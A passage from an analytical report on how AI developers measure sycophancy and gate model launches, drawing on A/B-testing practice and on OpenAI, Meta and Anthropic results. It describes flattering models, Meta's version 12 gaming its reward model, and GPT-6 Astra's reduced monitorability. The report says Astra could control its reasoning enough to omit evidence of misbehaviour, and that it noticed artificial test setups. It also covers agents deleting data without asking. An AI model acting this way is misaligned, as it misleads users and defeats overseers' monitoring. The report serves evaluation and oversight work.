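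At that rate, graders would fault an unchanged model about 17 points more often after ten months. A developer with an absolute limit could block a harmless update, or conclude that its model had become worse when only the graders had changed. For sycophancy, standards could also loosen, because people who talk to flattering chatbots every day may come to regard flattery as normal. Chen and colleagues didn't study this, so it is a guess, but loosening would be more dangerous because the score would improve while the model stayed the same.

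Comparisons between two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model showed no trend. But a developer can't simply replace its scores with side-by-side comparisons, because users in Ibrahim's fifth study preferred the sycophantic chatbot when comparing side by side.

A developer can keep the scores and correct them with old answers. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other pairs of models and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The developer could do something similar by mixing stored answers from an old model into each batch, without telling the graders which are which. Suppose graders fault 20% of the old answers in March and 30% of the same answers in December. If they fault 32% of the new model's answers in December, the new model is 2 percentage points worse than the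 old one, not 12.

The same precaution works when the judge is a model. Li's group used GPT-4.1 as a judge, and Klem and Peters used GPT-4o. If a developer replaces its judge with a newer model, the scores may change even though the answers haven't, so the new judge should first grade the old answers. OpenAI warns that its definitions and tools for sensitive conversations will change, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. It could still compare the figures if it kept the old conversations and graded them again.

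### A limit in both directions

A model can pass a test of unwarranted agreement simply by disagreeing with everything, so the test set needs equal numbers of prompts where the user is wrong and where the user is right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes using this balance in training. For each trivia question, the researchers wrote one prompt in which the user believes a wrong answer and one in which the user believes the right answer. They then trained the model to correct the first user and agree with the second.

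Suppose model A agrees with 20% of wrong opinions and contradicts 5% of right ones, while model B agrees with 5% of wrong opinions and contradicts 30% of right ones. On a test that contains only wrong opinions, B looks four times better. But if 80% of users' opinions are right, A responds wrongly to 8% of all opinions and B to 25%. A guardrail should therefore have separate limits for unwarranted agreement and unwarranted disagreement.

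Changing an answer under pressure also needs two limits. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving in to a user who merely insists from changing an answer in response to real evidence. It tests several common ways of reducing sycophancy and finds that when they make a model give in less, they frequently make it worse at accepting evidence too. The two behaviours seem to depend partly on the same model components. A stubborn model would score well on Anthropic's criterion that Claude should keep its position when challenged, unless the judge also checks whether the user had a point.

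A model can be accurate and still be too cold. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor. Yet when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users missed the older model's warmth. Some may have missed its flattery and others its ordinary kindness.

A developer can separate these by scoring an answer's tone and its position independently, as Li and colleagues did. "I'm sorry, that sounds like an awful week, and I think you owe your sister an apology" is warm and still critical. A model whose answers become less warm while its positions stay the same has lost something useful. If its answers stay as warm but are more often critical of the user when the user is at fault, the model has improved, even if its ratings fall.

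Usage would be a poor measure of coldness, because people may return less often to a model that flatters them less. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The complaint may have been fair. But if OpenAI used daily visits to set the lower limit on warmth, that limit would favour the same kind of model as the April test did, and a less sycophantic version could fail for being too cold.

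## Launch gates at AI developers and what they take from A/B testing

A developer can use a sycophancy score to block a launch only if it has decided what score is unacceptable and who must act on it. OpenAI and Meta have published a good deal about how they test new models, but few of these tests have a stated limit, and most of those limits are for risks other than sycophancy.

### OpenAI's promises of May 2025

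After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems with hallucination (invented facts), deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release. It also promised to block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when the A/B results look good. At least on paper, an expert tester's feeling that a model is slightly off can therefore count formally in launch decisions.

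OpenAI also made smaller promises. It was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, and it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. For some launches, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model first. Volunteers are a poor sample for estimating how the average user will react, but they may be good at spotting faults. After the April release, OpenAI's most vocal users complained about the flattery right away.

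OpenAI did not publish a rule to go with the main promise, so it is unclear how many testers have to object, how strongly, or who decides that the company has answered them. It would make little sense to set a numerical margin for a tester's feeling, but a company can set the procedure in advance. For example, if three of ten testers independently report the same fault, the launch could wait until somebody outside the product team has measured the fault.

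### Sycophancy scores since then

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first big test of the new process. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model (64% lower than GPT-4o) and 4.0 for the version that reasons before answering (72% lower). Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* gives preliminary live results for the main model, with sycophancy down 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

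The live figures are more interesting because in April OpenAI's A/B test had no metric that could reveal sycophancy, and a few months later it had one. The offline score also predicted the live result quite well, although if the same kind of automatic judge produced both, they share its errors.

GPT-5 would have passed almost any comparison with GPT-4o, so its scores can't show what OpenAI would have done with a worse model. Anthropic's published results have the same limitation. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), an online fact-check, the company's Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. This doesn't show whether Anthropic would have stopped the release if sycophancy had risen.

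OpenAI's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, are less informative about sycophancy. The card for the August update of ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has headings for disallowed content, mental health and hallucinations but none for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's most capable model, also gives no separate score for sycophancy in its chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. Both cards report on emotional reliance, which overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can be sycophantic without making anyone dependent on it, for example by praising a hopeless business plan.

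OpenAI may still measure sycophancy without publishing the result, or measure part of it under another name. Digital Trends reports that the company's new mental health benchmark also covers everyday conversations about relationships and stress, where too much agreement can do harm. The models have probably improved, whether or not a launch gate was the reason. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

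### A significant loss that did not stop a release

The August 2026 card shows how OpenAI treats a bad score. The company compared its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the June version of the model it would replace. In one set of tests, a simulated user tries to provoke harmful answers over long conversations. The table gives the share of the model's messages that broke OpenAI's safety policies.

| Subject of the conversation | June model | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
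|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% |

OpenAI calls the two models "largely comparable" on these tests, except for a statistically significant loss on self-harm. This follows the logic of a deterioration test, which flags a loss only if it is statistically significant. The rate of bad messages about emotional reliance more than tripled, but the test was too small to rule out chance. A difference of this size would have been significant with about 240 independent answers from each model. A non-inferiority test with a margin of one percentage point would have failed the new model on emotional reliance at any sample size, because the measured loss was 2.8 points.

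OpenAI released the model despite the self-harm result. It said that in its online experiments it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and that it would investigate why the offline and online results differed.

OpenAI had also let favourable live results outweigh a warning in April 2025. It had a better case for doing so this time, because the live experiment measured the harm itself instead of users' approval, and the offline conversations were deliberately harder than ordinary ones. But "no increase observed" is again only the result of a deterioration test, and harms this rare take very large groups to detect. The card doesn't give the size of the experiment, so an outsider can't tell how large an increase it could have missed. Digital Trends reports that by October OpenAI's newer models followed its policies in roughly 99%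 of responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, so the loss did not last if the tests are comparable.

The same card reports significant losses on graphic violence and sexual content. For sexual content, OpenAI relied on an extra filter outside the model. Sometimes a closer look shows that a low score doesn't reflect a fault in the model. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI attributes a low score on hate speech to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A rule that automatically blocked a launch after any loss would have stopped that model for no good reason, much as a rigid guardrail on loading time would have stopped MSN's harmless change to its links.

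OpenAI's safety evaluations therefore work more like Airbnb's guardrails than like a veto, since a bad result leads to an investigation but doesn't necessarily stop the launch. At Airbnb, though, the teams that would suffer from the change take part in the review. OpenAI's card doesn't identify who accepted the self-harm result.

### Blocking, trading and simulating with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied a stricter gate to Astra because it had judged the model capable of finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without human guidance. Before employees could use Astra, it had to pass what OpenAI calls "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether a model respects restrictions and stays within its task. OpenAI then allowed only limited internal use at first, and later made the model more widely available to employees. Starting the ramp inside the company makes sense when the model could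 do damage before any customer has it.

OpenAI accepted a loss on another measure, monitorability, which is how easily a second program can detect misbehaviour, for example from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor. In a related test, researchers told the models to write this reasoning in odd ways, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. A model with this much control over its written reasoning could also leave out evidence of misbehaviour.

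OpenAI made a weighted judgement when it released Astra, letting better results on alignment evaluations outweigh a loss of monitorability. For the future it promises something closer to a guardrail. It will not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. It doesn't give the limit, and the word "further" suggests that losses will be measured from Astra's already lower level.

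The Astra card also describes a kind of A/B test without live users. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete the final turn of each with simulated tools, leaving the earlier turns unchanged. A monitoring program checked for actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting data without asking, and flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's. Because both models worked on the same tasks, differences between users could not distort the comparison.

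A developer could do the same for sycophancy without exposing users to bad advice. It could take real conversations in which people ask for advice, have the current model and the candidate each write the next answer without sending it, and count how often each model criticizes the user.

This method has two weaknesses. It replaces only the last answer, so it would miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation. The model may also detect that the situation is artificial. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The result held up when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned this possibility, but a model can detect that a situation is artificial without mentioning it in its reasoning.

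### Meta's tests of engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete use of A/B testing for model updates that any developer has published. Meta built a model for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers' stated goal was to improve users' engagement. They developed 15 versions of the model and released the product publicly in July 2024, after the seventh version.

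Each new version went through a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm. For the same precision, this takes five times as much total traffic as an even split of all users, but it exposes fewer people to a bad version and a company of Meta's size can afford it. The tests had two success metrics:

- Engagement breadth is the share of periods in the test, for example days, in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group.
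- Engagement depth is the total amount of engagement divided by the number of users who were active at all.

Depth would be a dangerous criterion by itself, so using breadth as well is a sensible precaution. Suppose 400 heavy users in the control group send 20 messages each and 100 light users send two each, which gives a depth of 16.4. If a new version drives away all the light users and changes nothing else, depth rises 22% to 20, even though the product has lost a fifth of its active users. Breadth falls by 3.4% if the heavy users are active every day and the light users one day in seven.

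Seven of the eight versions tested after the public release increased engagement. Version 11 raised depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8%.

Version 12 was the version that failed. In its live test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta trains its models with a reward model, a program trained on human annotators' judgments of which answers are more engaging. Before a live test, the company calculates a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's answer above the old one's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on prompts from real users but only 43.7% on prompts from Meta's internal testers. It had learned to write answers that scored well with the reward model instead of answers that users liked, and its use of emojis had also risen sharply.

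Nie and colleagues responded by deciding that the win rate should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between the two sets of prompts should count as a warning. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again. This is weak evidence that the limits helped, because there were only three versions and the team had also changed its data and its instructions to annotators.

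The ceiling is a good idea because it treats a suspiciously good result as a possible fault, as LinkedIn's risk formula does. But it is designed to protect engagement and doesn't protect users. If flattery makes people chat more, the reward model's results will match the live test's, and nothing will look wrong. Each update in a series could make the characters a little more flattering, win 60% of comparisons and pass.

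Meta also tracked 11 features of the model's answers, including preachiness and refusals, but none of them measures sycophancy. Trying to improve some of them could make the model more sycophantic. Over the 15 versions, the share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Most people would welcome both changes, but an automatic judge might label an answer preachy for telling a man he should have asked before taking his sister's car.

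Nie and colleagues knew about the problem. They found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common. They compare this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT, though such phrases are closer to politeness than to unwarranted agreement. Partly for this reason, Meta doesn't use predicted thumbs-up directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, but it still uses the predictions to help choose which answers the model should learn to imitate. Keeping them out of the reward makes training safer, but it doesn't add a check before launch.

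The company does have gates for other harms. A new version must pass automated safety evaluations and a review by red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful answers.

### Which checks can stop a launch

The table sorts these checks by what the developer appears to do with a bad result. Some labels are inferences from single cases.

| Developer | Check | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | User ratings, preferences and usage in live tests | Success metrics |
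| OpenAI | Review of behaviour and personality | Guardrail without a published limit |
| OpenAI | Tests of self-harm, violence and sexual content | Guardrails that lead to a review |
| OpenAI | Alignment evaluations before internal use of Astra | Guardrail that blocks |
| OpenAI | Monitorability | Tracked so far; a limit promised |
| OpenAI | Sycophancy scores for GPT-5 | Tracked; no known limit |
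| Anthropic | Sycophancy scores for Claude | Tracked; no known limit |
| Meta | Engagement breadth and depth | Success metrics |
| Meta | Reward model's win rate | Success metric with a ceiling of 65% |
| Meta | Safety evaluations and red-teaming | Guardrail that blocks |
| Meta | Tone, refusals and formatting | Tracked and corrected in later versions |

The firmest gates cover direct harms such as hacking or dangerous instructions. This is partly reasonable, since a single failure can be catastrophic and people mostly agree on what counts as one. Sycophancy does less damage per answer, and experts disagree about individual cases. A generous limit can allow for both differences, so neither justifies having no limit on sycophancy.

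### What carries over from A/B testing

Some practices of web companies would work for sycophancy almost unchanged. Others need repair, and one fails.

| Practice | Verdict | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written in advance | Carries over intact | Set each limit before anyone sees the results |
| Escalation to affected teams | Carries over intact | Give the review to people who don't answer for growth |
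| Mandatory metric set | Needs change | Include unwarranted agreement and unwarranted disagreement, by subject |
| Ramps | Needs change | Choose ordinary users at random and wait for slower evidence |
| Holdbacks | Needs change | Keep an old model running for a small group |
| Guardrails on user behaviour | Fails for sycophancy | Use them for crashes, delays and refusals |

Developers can write launch rules in advance without new statistics if they are willing to commit to them. Meta's ceiling shows that a developer can set a numerical limit for a model update. But the paper that reports the ceiling gives it as 65% in one place and 70% in another, which shows how easily a limit can drift.

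A mandatory metric set must cover small experiments as well as the final launch. Meta runs an A/B test for each promising change to its training recipe and reports breadth and depth every time. When it compared two methods of reinforcement learning, it switched to the one that gave 1.52% more breadth. If one method had also produced more sycophancy, those two metrics would not have shown it, and the choice would have carried over to every later version. A developer should therefore measure sycophancy whenever it compares training methods.

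AI developers already use ramps, but often for a different purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes how the company, at the request of the US government, first gave the models to a small group of trusted partners. This is a good way to limit misuse by hackers but a poor way to discover sycophancy, because the partners are not a random sample of users and are unlikely to ask the model for personal advice. To catch sycophancy, a ramp needs a stage with randomly chosen ordinary users, and the developer has to judge their conversations instead of counting their visits.

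Total engagement with Meta's characters grew over nine months, but Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the model updates don't account for all of the growth. With a holdback, a small random group of users kept on an early version, Meta could have separated the effect of the updates from other causes. It could also have surveyed both groups for harms that develop slowly.

Guardrails on user behaviour fail because they usually set a floor, so they can block a less sycophantic model but not a more sycophantic one. A developer could set a ceiling instead. If a change to the model's personality raised daily use by an unusual amount, the company would have to find out why before launching it. The April update might well have triggered such a rule. Useful features would cause false alarms, since they raise engagement too. For example, breadth rose by 1.7% when Meta's characters began to produce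 images on request. But a reviewer can easily recognize a new feature as the cause, and a ceiling that only starts a review adds little work.

### Who holds the veto

All of these practices depend on somebody who can refuse a launch and has no strong reason to approve it. At OpenAI, the pressure to approve grew during 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2023, Nick Turley caused controversy within the company when he began to track how often people used ChatGPT, as OpenAI had until then judged its products by whether the research impressed people. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to employees that linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen".

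With a goal like this, an update that raises daily use by 1% delivers a fifth of the year-end target. A manager responsible for that target would find it hard to reject the update because some testers think it flatters people. The manager may also sincerely take the rise in usage as a sign that the product has improved, and will often be right.

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the *Times* that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and she too described return visits as a sign of usefulness. That position is defensible. A goal for daily users is also less harmful than a goal for time spent, because someone who asks one cooking question a day counts as much as someone who talks to the chatbot all night.

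A count of returning users can't establish that their engagement is healthy. OpenAI and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. But it does mean that developers need to measure whether use is healthy separately from how much people use the product, and that someone who isn't responsible for growth should decide when a launch fails that measure.

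Outside pressure might supply such a person, or at least a reason to appoint one. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026, demanding records on subjects including model sycophancy and user retention. *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) also describes a request for documents. A demand for records doesn't oblige OpenAI to run any test before a release. But asking about both sycophancy and retention was a good choice, because the records could show whether the company saw a conflict between reducing sycophancy and retaining users, and how it decided.

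Eight states went further and sued OpenAI in October. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that win users' trust and can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that prosecutors described a "reckless pursuit of profit". Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, blamed "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails", according to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). No court has yet established that these allegations are true.

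The states want penalties and damages, as well as court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Damages put a price on the harm, like the cost of an unsubscribe in Amazon's email formula, and a company may decide that the extra users are worth that price. A court order would work more like a guardrail in A/B testing, since no gain in users would excuse a violation. But to enforce an order against sycophancy, a judge would need a way to recognize it, and would face the same disagreement among experts that developers do.
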